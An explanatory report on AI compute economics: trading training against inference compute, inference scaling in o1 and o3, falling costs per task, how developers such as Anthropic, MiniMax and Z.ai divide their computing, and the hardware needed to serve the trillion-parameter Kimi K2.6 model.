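Overtraining is one of several ways to swap one kind of compute for the other. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how far each of them can go without changing performance:

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16-fold | 5-fold |
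| Pruning | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Searching through possible moves in a board game | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Many attempts, if checking answers is expensive | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Many attempts, if checking answers is cheap | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

In each row, one kind of compute goes up as the other goes down. Overtraining can cut inference compute to about a fifth in exchange for 16 times the training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson leave out anything beyond the point where the exchange becomes worse than six to one. They estimate that beyond that point, a tenfold cut in inference compute takes 100 times the training compute. Pruning removes the weights closest to zero and retrains the rest, usually over many rounds. Removing 20% of the weights each time until a tenth are left takes about 4.5 times the original training compute.

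The last two rows of the table show the opposite approach, in which the developer trains a weaker model and lets it try each problem many times. The very wide range in the last row applies only to tasks such as programming, where a computer can test each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in that range because they extrapolated well beyond their data. The pruning figures come from image models and the search figures from the board game Hex, so they may not apply to language models.

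Combining techniques usually saves less compute than their separate figures suggest. Overtraining and pruning, for example, both reduce the number of parameters, so their savings overlap. Villalobos and Atkinson expect a combination to cut compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, unless checking answers takes little compute.

Overtraining and repeated attempts work well together, at least in small models. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) choose a model's size, its training data and the number of attempts per question together. If a model gets a question right with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The attempts use 2Nk compute, where N is the number of parameters, so a model with a tenth of the parameters can make ten times as many attempts with the same inference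 compute.

Roberts and colleagues gave every model the same training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and every question the same inference budget of 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. That inference budget allows one attempt by a 901-million-parameter model or 27 attempts by a 37-million-parameter model. On simple reasoning questions, the small model found a correct answer 57.9% of the time and the large one 18.4%. An overtrained model scored highest on all eight tasks, although on three of them its score was below 2%. After fine-tuning, the best number of training tokens per parameter was somewhat lower but still above Chinchilla's, and an overtrained model still scored highest on all three tasks they tried.

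All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks are easy. The score also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so it assumes that somebody can pick out the right one. For a program with automatic tests that is reasonable, but for a legal opinion it isn't. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studies a much simplified mathematical model and finds that further training makes repeated attempts more effective, up to a limit set by the hardest problems. His rule is to train until that limit is near and then pay for more attempts. (Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, also spend more computation on each answer.)

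### Should a developer spend equally on training and inference?

A developer that can trade training compute for inference compute at a steady rate can reduce its total compute by balancing the two. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute to a tenth, the developer can use 10 units for each and get the same performance with 20 units in total instead of 101.

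The general rule covers unequal exchange rates. Suppose that multiplying training compute by 10^β divides inference compute by 10^α. A small step in that direction adds an amount proportional to β × (training compute) and saves an amount proportional to α × (inference compute). At the cheapest point the two must be equal, since otherwise a step one way or the other would reduce the total. It follows that:

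- share for training = α ÷ (α + β)
- share for inference = β ÷ (α + β)

With Villalobos and Atkinson's figures for overtraining (α = 0.7, β = 1.2), inference should take 63% of the compute and training the rest. One would need ten times as much as the other only if α were ten times β or a tenth of it, and none of the measured tradeoffs is that uneven. Epoch AI concludes that the two should get roughly comparable amounts of compute.

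The rule assumes that the developer knows the demand in advance and can still trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. If the developer has already used every way of making inference cheaper, inference compute can grow without limit. The rule also assumes that all compute costs the same, although inference happens later, when chips are cheaper, and uses a smaller share of each chip's peak speed.

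Sardana and colleagues' method makes it possible to test the rule when the demand forecast is wrong. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the three models below all reach a loss of 1.96. Each is the cheapest choice for one of the three levels of demand. The figures are total compute, in units of 10²³ FLOP:

| Model | 5 trillion tokens | 18 trillion tokens | 88 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.4 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion training tokens | 4.9 | 9.1 | 32.1 |
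| 11.7 billion parameters, 5.9 trillion training tokens | 5.3 | 8.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (15 trillion training tokens) | 8.0 | 10.1 | 21.3 |

Splitting compute equally between training and inference is best only when demand is about 18 trillion tokens. Inference should take 34% of the compute at 5 trillion tokens and 66% at 88 trillion. Demand therefore has to grow almost 18-fold to move inference's best share from a third to two thirds, which supports Epoch AI's looser claim that neither training nor inference should use far more compute than the other.

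Equal spending is also a good choice for a developer that doesn't know the demand. The 11.7-billion-parameter model uses only 9% more compute than the best choice if demand is 5 trillion tokens, and 16% more if it is 88 trillion. Planning for one extreme and getting the other is much worse. Llama 3 8B uses 65% more than the best choice at 5 trillion tokens, and the 16.4-billion-parameter model uses 51% more at 88 trillion. Since the formula overestimates the benefit of very long training, a real 8-billion-parameter model would probably do worse than it does here.

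Whether long training is worthwhile depends on the total demand over a model's life, which may be short. Epoch AI cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. A single model with that much traffic would reach 5 trillion tokens in 50 days, 18 trillion in six months and 88 trillion in two years and five months. If a better model replaces it after a few months, a developer that counts only FLOP should train a larger model for less time than Meta did. Long training pays off much sooner when generation leaves most of a chip's speed unused, as in Sardana and colleagues' dollar figures.

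There is little evidence on how companies divide their computing between training and inference. Villalobos and Atkinson cite measurements from Google's data centres, where inference used 60% of the computing for machine learning in three sample weeks between 2019 and 2021. That share is close to what the rule predicts, but the measurements predate the boom in chatbots and cover every kind of machine learning, not just language models.

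Anyone can download Llama 3 8B and run it at their own expense, so Meta paid for all of the training but only some of the inference. Minimising its own costs would therefore have called for less overtraining than minimising everyone's combined costs. Meta also wanted people to use the model, and many of them have computers that can hold 8 billion parameters but not 30 billion. They could not have run a larger model with the same loss, whatever its price per token.

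A developer that expects heavy use but isn't sure of it can also wait for the demand to appear, then distil a smaller replacement from the model it already has. This avoids the risk of wasting compute on overtraining a model that few people use.

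## Spending more computation on each answer in o1 and o3

Meta used extra computation to train Llama 3 8B so that the model would need less to run. OpenAI instead designed o1, which it previewed in September 2024, to use more computation on each answer. o1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes a long chain of thought before it answers. There it splits the problem into steps, tries an approach, checks the result and often starts again. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to do this.

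The model generates each token of the chain in the same way as a token of the answer, so a fixed price per token doesn't mean a fixed price per answer:

- compute per answer ≈ 2 × N × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

A model with 8 billion parameters needs 8 × 10¹² FLOP to write a 500-token reply. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 41 times as much. If it makes ten such attempts, it needs ten times that amount. Using more computation per answer in either of these ways is called inference scaling.

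Long chains also make each token more expensive to produce, because the KV cache grows with the text. In a model with Llama 3 8B's design, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token. An H100 that holds the 16 GB of weights has 64 GB left, which is enough for about 490 conversations of 1,000 tokens each but only eight of 55,000 tokens. If memory bandwidth is the only limit, the chip can produce a total of about 20,000 tokens per second with the short conversations and about 360 with the long ones. Despite this difference, providers usually charge the same for early and late tokens in a chain.

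### o1's two curves

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two graphs of its accuracy on the AIME, a difficult maths exam for American secondary-school students. In one, accuracy rises with the computation spent on reinforcement learning. In the other, it rises with the computation spent on each answer. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances multiply the computation by equal factors, and OpenAI left the numbers off. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives these approximate readings for a hundredfold increase:

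| Where the extra computation goes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 33% | 66% | about 17 |
| Each answer | 20% | 80% | 30 |

The second curve depends on the first kind of spending, since a model without this training gets much less out of a longer chain.

OpenAI also reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% when it gave the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. (GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length, solved 12%.) Going from one attempt to 64 added nine percentage points, or about five per tenfold increase in computation, compared with 30 on the curve above. Some of that difference is because the last few problems are the hardest.

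### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, OpenAI presented results for o3, the successor to o1, on ARC-AGI-1. This is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested o3 at two settings on 100 puzzles that it had not published:

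| | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per task | 330,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per task at o1's prices | $20 | about $3,400 |
| Cost per task at o1-pro's prices | about $200 | about $34,000 |

The table has two rows for cost because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize first estimated the cost using the price of o1, then decided in 2025 that o1-pro, which costs ten times as much per token, was a better basis for the estimate. For comparison, it estimated that paying people to solve the puzzles would cost about $5 per puzzle.

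The average attempt was about 55,000 tokens long at both settings, so essentially all the extra computation at the high setting went into more attempts. Using 172 times as much computation halved the error rate, but that was again a gain of only about five points per tenfold increase. If each stream of tokens counts as one copy of the model, a single answer at the high setting needed the output of 1,024 copies. A company that could run a million copies of o3 could therefore have worked on fewer than a thousand of these puzzles at a time.

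Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the same benchmark in early 2026, at $0.52 per task. The low setting of o3 scored much lower and cost 38 times as much per task by the lower estimate, or nearly 400 times as much by the higher one.

The size of the fall is uncertain because the starting price is a guess. The price may also have fallen further on ARC-AGI-1 than for reasoning in general, because the test's format and many of its puzzles had been public for years and OpenAI had trained o3 on public training puzzles. Still, a result that needed an enormous amount of computation at the end of 2024 cost less than a dollar just over a year later, and even a large error in the estimates wouldn't change that.

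### Ord's argument that the costs recur

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that reasoning models put AI companies in a worse economic position than earlier models did. Epoch AI summarises his argument in two parts.

The first is that reinforcement learning improves a model mainly by teaching it to make good use of longer outputs. In that case, getting the gains means paying for a longer output every time. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, so each user's share shrinks as their number grows, but every new question adds the cost of another long chain of thought.

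The second part is that reinforcement learning uses computation very inefficiently. Ord observed that o1's training curve is about half as steep as its inference curve. Because the scale is logarithmic, the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in training as in inference. A developer would therefore need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the improvement from 100 times more inference. Ord found this broadly consistent with o3's training curve and with the improvements from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5.

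He concludes that as reinforcement learning approaches its practical limits, developers will have to rely on inference scaling, which gives a model more time to think without making each step any smarter. Progress from adding computation would then slow down considerably. (Ord has also written about what inference scaling means for laws that regulate models by their training compute.)

The 10,000-fold figure is sensitive to the slope. The readings in the table above give 33 points per hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning, and at that rate a rise of 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much. The gap between the two figures comes from rounding the slope down to exactly half. If a better training method doubled the slope, the figure would drop from 10,000 to 100.

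Even if the figure is right, reinforcement learning may still be a good use of compute. Suppose that 100 times as much of it lets a model reach the same score with a tenth of the inference. By the rule for balancing training against inference, a developer then minimises its total compute by using a third of it for reinforcement learning and two thirds for inference. A company with a billion users can save compute overall with a very inefficient training method if each answer then needs less. But this assumes that reinforcement learning can replace inference, and Ord's first point is that it often can't. If reinforcement learning improves a model only by enabling it to write more, the developer can't use it to reduce inference.

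### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI agrees that for problems a model can already solve with enough inference, adding inference is usually more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. It also agrees that harder tasks often have more steps, and that training doesn't seem to get models to do many more steps per token. But it disputes that the costs persist, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls so quickly.

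Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems that Epoch AI maintains. Two OpenAI models reached a score of about 27%:

| Model | Date | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | April 2025 | 43 million |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | December 2025 | 5 million |

The number of tokens fell more than eightfold, but the cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. Someone who tracked only the price per token would have concluded that AI was getting more expensive. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold in a year, at the low end of Epoch AI's very rough estimate that costs generally fall 5 to 10 times a year. At the top of that range, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI first does it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

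The fall has several causes. Chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Distillation and better training let smaller models match older, larger ones. Better software lowers the cost per token, such as by compressing the KV cache. Models also reach the same answer in fewer steps, partly because developers train them to be concise. For example, Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much less wordy than Claude Sonnet 3.7's.

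Epoch AI also questions the evidence on reinforcement learning. It thinks that a few points read off an unlabelled graph can't support a strong conclusion, and that developers had little reason to make the training efficient while it was only a small part of the total cost. It cites one comparison in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one called GRPO. That comparison used much less computation than o1 or o3 did, so it shows that the slope can change but not what it is at a leading company today.

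Epoch AI has better evidence for its claim that the cost burden won't last than for its hope that training will bring better returns. But the burden remains for people who want the best available performance. They pay the high initial price for each new ability, and by the time it is cheap they may be using a newer model on a harder problem. Ord's argument is about these frontier costs, while Epoch AI's figures measure the cost of work that was at the frontier a year ago.

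### Falling prices and rising bills

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running many models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they estimated that more efficient algorithms cut the price about threefold each year. Over the same period, running the newest models on a benchmark became more expensive because developers made models larger and had them reason for longer.

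Their estimate matches Epoch AI's but doesn't independently confirm it, because they used Epoch AI's data along with another company's. Epoch AI has also published a much wider range, from 9 to 900 times a year depending on the level of performance. Epoch AI now considers that work a poor guide to reasoning models because the work doesn't account for them, and thinks it is unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models for benchmarks.

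All of these estimates rely on benchmarks, which tend to overstate the abilities of small distilled models. Epoch AI acknowledges that such models are often more brittle in other uses, and that there is probably a size below which no model can have strong general abilities. There is good evidence that a given level of ability gets much cheaper every year, but the figure of 5 to 10 times is more reliable for test scores than for real work.

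For real work, a more useful measure is the price of a completed task:

- price per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose that one model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each completed task costs 40 cents on average. Another costs $25 per million but uses 10,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time, so a completed task costs 28 cents. The model with the higher price per token is cheaper to use. (The formula assumes that the user can recognise a failure at no cost and try again. When a person has to check the result, the success rate matters even more.)

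Developers have begun to advertise savings on this basis. Anthropic claims that its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of a lower price and better efficiency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

Falling prices haven't reduced the total computation people use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the number of tokens the world's hardware could produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. Much of the demand comes from agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by itself. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, the programming agent Codex accounted for 63.3% of the tokens used by OpenAI's business users, although only 17.3% of those users had it. A business user with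 Codex therefore used at least eight times as many tokens as one without. Among individual customers, the ratio was at least 28.

A lower price also doesn't necessarily mean that a model needs less hardware. If the saving comes from shorter reasoning or cheaper chips, the weights take up as much memory as before. In the FrontierMath example, the later model used far fewer tokens but each one cost more, which doesn't suggest that the model was smaller. A more concise model helps someone with a gaming computer only if the model fits in that computer's memory.

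Inference scaling does help home users in another way, because a small model can make up for some of its weakness by reasoning for longer. The user pays only for electricity but has to wait. At 50 tokens per second, one of o3's 55,000-token attempts would take about 18 minutes, and all 1,024 attempts, run one after another, would take 13 days.

### Generating tokens in order to train

Training and inference were fairly distinct for GPT-3. OpenAI trained the model on text that people had written, then used the finished model to generate new text. With reinforcement learning, the model also has to generate text during training, because it learns from its own attempts. After the weights change, the updated model generates a new set of attempts.

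*sGPO* counts 10N operations per token, of which generating the attempts takes 2N, or a fifth. Generation can take a much larger share of the time, because chips generate text inefficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in ordinary training but no more than 20% in reinforcement learning. If chips reach 5% of peak speed while generating and 30% during the rest, generation takes 60% of the time.

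The model also learns less from each token. In ordinary training, every token gives it a prediction to correct. In reinforcement learning, it may write 50,000 tokens and receive a single score for the whole attempt. If its attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from a method that compares them, though the developer still has to pay for generating them.

Other work is just as hard to classify. In distillation, the teacher model performs inference, but the purpose is to train another model. The same applies when a company's engineers use its own model to write the code for the next one. Accountants generally classify such work by purpose, as research and development (R&D), even though the chips are generating text much as they do for customers.

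Generating attempts takes only as much memory as inference, so chips poorly suited to ordinary training can do this part of the work, as long as they regularly receive the updated weights. Hardware that a company bought to serve customers can also generate attempts at night, when fewer people are using it.

### How developers divide their computing

Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing, but several have recently disclosed more while preparing to go public. Most of the figures are for money spent rather than FLOP. The companies also group spending by purpose, so R&D includes a lot of inference.

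| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion | at most 44% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion | at most 27% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

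Tom's Hardware estimated the Anthropic figures from the company's filing, and the figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from an Epoch AI breakdown. Anthropic also spent up to $640 million in the first half of 2026 on free access to Claude, which would bring the total for serving all users to about a third of its computing. Press reports had suggested a more even split for 2025 of $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving customers.

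Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two half-years, but the share of its computing that went to paying customers fell. Anthropic states that demand exceeds the computing it has available, so the share partly reflects how much it chose to reserve for its own work. Its R&D figure also includes its employees' use of Claude, so we can't work out from these numbers how much of the computing went to training models.

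OpenAI, by contrast, used roughly equal amounts of computing for R&D and inference in 2025, after R&D took the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Only a small part of R&D computing goes to the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu estimate the shares as follows:

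| Company | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest pays for experiments, training data generation, and unreleased models. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is uncertain, and without the company's video models the figure is about 12%. Denain and Wu expected companies that follow the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can see what has already worked. MiniMax's figure fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final run probably accounts for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the money.

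These figures bear on Epoch AI's earlier argument that training and inference should get roughly comparable amounts of compute. That argument concerns a final training run and the use of the model it produces, so inference should be compared with final training runs rather than with all R&D. MiniMax's final training runs cost about $32 million over a year, and it spent $38 million on inference in nine months. Z.ai's cost about $27 million over a year, and it spent $9 million on inference in six months. Adjusted for the length of the periods, training and inference spending are within about a factor of two of each other at both companies. This is consistent with the argument, but it is weak evidence because it comes from two small companies with uncertain figures.

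Josh You (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Citing Anthropic's amended filing, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that $5.0 billion of the quarter's bill was for short-term contracts, which cost the company much more than computing it orders years ahead. A company in this position has no large reserve of idle chips for running extra copies of a new model. To run more copies, it has to take computing away from customers or its own research, or rent more at a high price.

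## The hardware needed to run Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the size of their leading models, so outsiders can't work out how many copies a given set of chips could run. Open-weight models make this calculation possible. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, according to its model card, *Kimi K2.6*. In May 2026 the model was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of AI abilities, at about the level GPT-5 had reached nine months earlier.

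### How much memory the model takes

K2.6 has 61 layers, and 60 of them contain 384 sub-networks each, called experts. In each of these layers, a token passes through 8 of the 384, plus one shared expert that every token uses. An expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 weights, or 44 million weights in all:

- weights in all the selectable experts: 60 × 384 × 44 million = 1.015 trillion
- expert weights that one token uses: 60 × 9 × 44 million = 24 billion

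The other 8 billion active parameters mostly belong to attention, and every token uses them.

The files for Nvidia's 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6 total about 590 GB, more than the 500 GB Epoch AI gets by counting half a byte per weight. Nvidia quantises only the expert layers, according to its *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4*, so the other 8 billion weights stay at 16 bits and take up 16 GB. The format also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, which adds half a bit per weight, or 63 GB.

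The KV cache, by contrast, is small. K2.6 stores it in compressed form, at about 35 KB per token, compared with 130 KB for Llama 3 8B, a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI assumes an 8-bit cache for K2.6. A conversation that fills K2.6's 256,000-token context window needs about 9 GB of cache.

Nvidia's sample command for running K2.6 splits the model over four chips. Four B200s have 720 GB of memory, so one small server can run K2.6 for a few users at a time. Companies use bigger machines because these can serve far more people per chip.

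### A data-centre rack

The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that work almost as one machine. It has 13.4 TB of memory, which it can read at 576 TB per second, and it can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. K2.6's weights fill about 4% of the rack's memory.

Epoch AI calculates how fast such a rack could serve the model if each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. For B users at once, the work consists of:

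- arithmetic to read the prompts: about B milliseconds
- arithmetic to write the answers: about 0.5B milliseconds
- reading the weights from memory 1,000 times, at 500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s each: 868 milliseconds
- reading the users' caches 1,000 times: about 0.5B milliseconds

The rack can do the arithmetic for some users' prompts while it reads memory for other users' answers, a technique called chunked prefill. The total time for B users is therefore the larger of 1.5B and 868 + 0.5B milliseconds. These are equal at about 870 users, where the job takes 1.3 seconds and the rack reaches its maximum output of about 670,000 tokens per second. A more detailed calculation, which includes speculative decoding, gives 610,000 to 640,000 tokens per second.

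Real racks are slower, because chips rarely reach their advertised speeds and have to wait for one another. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. The formulas fitted the measurements best with arithmetic at 65% of its top speed, memory at 30%, and an extra 5 milliseconds per step. These adjustments lower the rack's output to about 400,000 tokens per second, enough for 11,000 users at 35 tokens per second each. A real rack also needs a batch larger than 870 to reach its top output, because the fixed 5-millisecond delay has to be spread over more users.

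The figure of 400,000 is extrapolated from measured runs that used much less hardware than a full rack, but it is at least the right order of magnitude. In a standard industry benchmark, the same type of rack produced 486,141 tokens per second with DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, according to NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*. The benchmark uses a different set of questions, so the two figures needn't match closely.

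### What longer prompts do to the rack

Epoch AI repeated the calculation for longer prompts and for all the GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 48,000 in total. Dividing by the number of racks gives an average for each:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Output of all racks, per second | Output per rack, per second | Users per rack at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
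| 8,000 | 20 billion | 420,000 | 12,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 3,600 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 10,000 | 300 |

Lengthening the prompt 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, cuts the output 40-fold. Because of attention, the longer prompt takes at least 60 times as much arithmetic to read by Epoch AI's formula, while the response stays at 1,000 tokens. In the idealised calculation, once prompts reach 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users instead of 870.

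The last row is probably too pessimistic for programming agents, which are the main users of such long texts. Epoch AI assumes that every request is new, so the rack has to process the entire prompt. An agent usually sends the same text again with a little added, and an operator that has kept the cache from the previous step only has to process the addition. The cache for a 128,000-token conversation takes up 4.5 GB, so a GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 such caches alongside the weights. According to SemiAnalysis, operators move the caches of long agent sessions to main memory or disk. They then have to load them back quickly when the agent continues.

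### A desktop workstation

A gaming card with 32 GB of memory can hold about a twentieth of K2.6. Some workstations, such as Apple's 2025 Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip, let the graphics processor use all of the computer's memory. That Mac Studio came with up to 512 GB, which it reads at 819 GB per second.

At the estimated 500 GB, the model would just fit in that, but the 590 GB version doesn't. Reducing the experts to 3 bits plus scaling factors would bring the whole model down to about 460 GB, leaving some 50 GB for the cache and the operating system.

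For a single user, the computer only has to read the active weights for each token. At 4 bits that is 32 billion × 0.5 bytes = 16 GB, which gives a simple ceiling:

- 819 GB/s ÷ 16 GB = 51 tokens per second

The 460 GB version keeps the attention weights at 16 bits, so the computer has to read about 27 GB per token and the maximum speed drops to about 30 tokens per second. Quantising those weights too would raise the maximum above 50, at some further risk to quality.

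Actual speeds will be lower than these ceilings. If the workstation used only 30% of its memory bandwidth, as Epoch AI inferred for data-centre chips, its speed would fall from 51 to 15 tokens per second. It should do better, because Epoch AI's figure includes the time chips spend exchanging data with each other. Independent measurements would narrow the range, but Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference at all system scales* lists its workstation tests as coming in late 2026.

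Long prompts are a bigger problem than slow text generation. If the workstation can do 30 trillion FLOP/s, it would need about 21 seconds to process an 8,000-token prompt and 23 minutes to process a 128,000-token one, by Epoch AI's formula. It can keep the cache afterwards, so the user waits that long only once per conversation. The machine is adequate for a patient person who asks short questions, but an agent that keeps opening new files would be very slow.

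### Why sharing makes the rack cheaper

A lone user benefits from the mixture-of-experts design because each token needs only about a fiftieth of the experts. Other users' tokens need different experts, so as more people share a machine, it has to read more of the model at each step, until it is reading all of it.

If tokens choose their experts independently, the share of experts that at least one of B users needs is 1 − (1 − 8/384)^B. With all weights at 4 bits and the cache left out, that gives:

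| Users at once | Share of experts read | Memory read per step | Memory read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| 10 | 19% | 102 GB | 10 GB |
| 100 | 88% | 451 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 870 | 100% | 513 GB | 0.6 GB |

Serving ten users at once would cut the weights read from memory per token to a tenth with a dense model, but K2.6 reads only a little more than a third less, because the users share few experts. Ten agents on the workstation could therefore write at most 80 tokens per second between them, compared with 51 for one agent alone. The large savings come only once the batch uses nearly every expert, because each additional user then adds almost no reading. That takes a company with thousands of customers rather than a family or a small office.

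The difference shows up in the cost. Suppose that a workstation costs $10,000 and draws 300 watts, that a rack costs $4 million and draws 120 kilowatts, and that both run without a break for four years:

| | Workstation | Rack |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 51 (ceiling) | 400,000 |
| Hardware cost per million tokens | $1.55 | $0.08 |
| Electricity per million tokens | 1.6 kWh | 0.08 kWh |

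On these assumptions, the rack costs 400 times as much as the workstation and produces nearly 8,000 times as many tokens, so each of its tokens costs about a twentieth as much in both hardware and electricity. The comparison favors the workstation by assuming it runs at its theoretical top speed.

Customers pay far more than 8 cents per million tokens. Moonshot AI charged $4 per million output tokens in May 2026, which Epoch AI guesses was close to its costs. Longer prompts could explain much of the gap, since the rack's hardware alone costs about $3 per million tokens with 128,000-token prompts. Idle hours, older chips, buildings and staff add to the cost.

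A $10,000 workstation would have to generate 2.5 billion tokens to recover its price at Moonshot AI's rate for output, ignoring electricity and what Moonshot AI charges for prompts. At 51 tokens per second, that would take 19 months of continuous use. Someone who used it for an hour a day would never recover the cost. People who buy such a machine for K2.6 presumably care more about privacy, or about being able to run the model without anyone's permission.

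Racks also have an advantage over older data-centre hardware. NVIDIA claimed in October 2025 that a GB200 rack could produce a million tokens for just over $0.10, at 75 tokens per second per user, compared with $1.56 on its earlier H200 chips. NVIDIA was describing its own product, although it drew on SemiAnalysis' public benchmark. It also credits better software with cutting the cost of running another model, gpt-oss-120b, from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens in two months. Estimates of a machine's output may therefore go out of date as its software improves.

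### Ways to run the model with too little memory

Storing each weight in fewer bits makes the model smaller. Without scaling factors, the experts take up 381 GB at 3 bits per weight and 254 GB at 2 bits. This reduces the model's quality, and experiments by Kumar and colleagues suggest that the loss rises steeply with each bit removed. Moonshot AI already distributes K2.6 at 4 bits, so it can be shrunk less than a model distributed at 16. Fitting the experts onto a 32 GB card would leave a quarter of a bit for each weight, which is far too little.

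**Slower memory.** The computer can keep the weights in ordinary main memory or on a disk and fetch them as it needs them. The answers stay the same, and the speed depends on how fast the weights arrive. At 16 GB per token, with typical round figures for bandwidth:

| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | Ceiling for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory of a large server | 400 GB/s | 25 tokens per second |
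| Main memory of an ordinary PC | 100 GB/s | 6 tokens per second |
| A fast solid-state disk | 10 GB/s | 0.6 tokens per second |

Few ordinary PCs have room for 500 GB of main memory, so most owners would have to run the model from disk. A graphics card helps somewhat because it can hold attention and the shared experts, which every token uses, leaving only about 10.6 GB per token to read from main memory or disk. That raises the PC's maximum speed to about 9 tokens per second with main memory and 0.9 with a disk. In eight hours, the disk version could write about 27,000 tokens, half as many as o3 used in a single attempt at an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The disk version is also slow to start, because a prompt of a few thousand tokens uses nearly all the experts, and reading the entire 500 GB takes 50 seconds.

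Two 512 GB workstations can comfortably hold the 590 GB version. The simplest arrangement puts the first 30 layers on one machine and the rest on the other. Little data has to pass between the machines, because the model represents each token between layers as 7,168 numbers, or 14 KB. But the second machine can't start on a token until the first has finished, so two machines are no faster than one for a single user, though two users could keep both busy.

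To speed up a single answer, the machines have to split each layer between them and exchange results about twice per layer, or 122 times per token. If each exchange takes 0.05 milliseconds over a good cable, the exchanges add only about 6 milliseconds per token. In a GB200 rack, each chip's link carries 1,800 GB per second, more than a thousand times as much as a fast office network.

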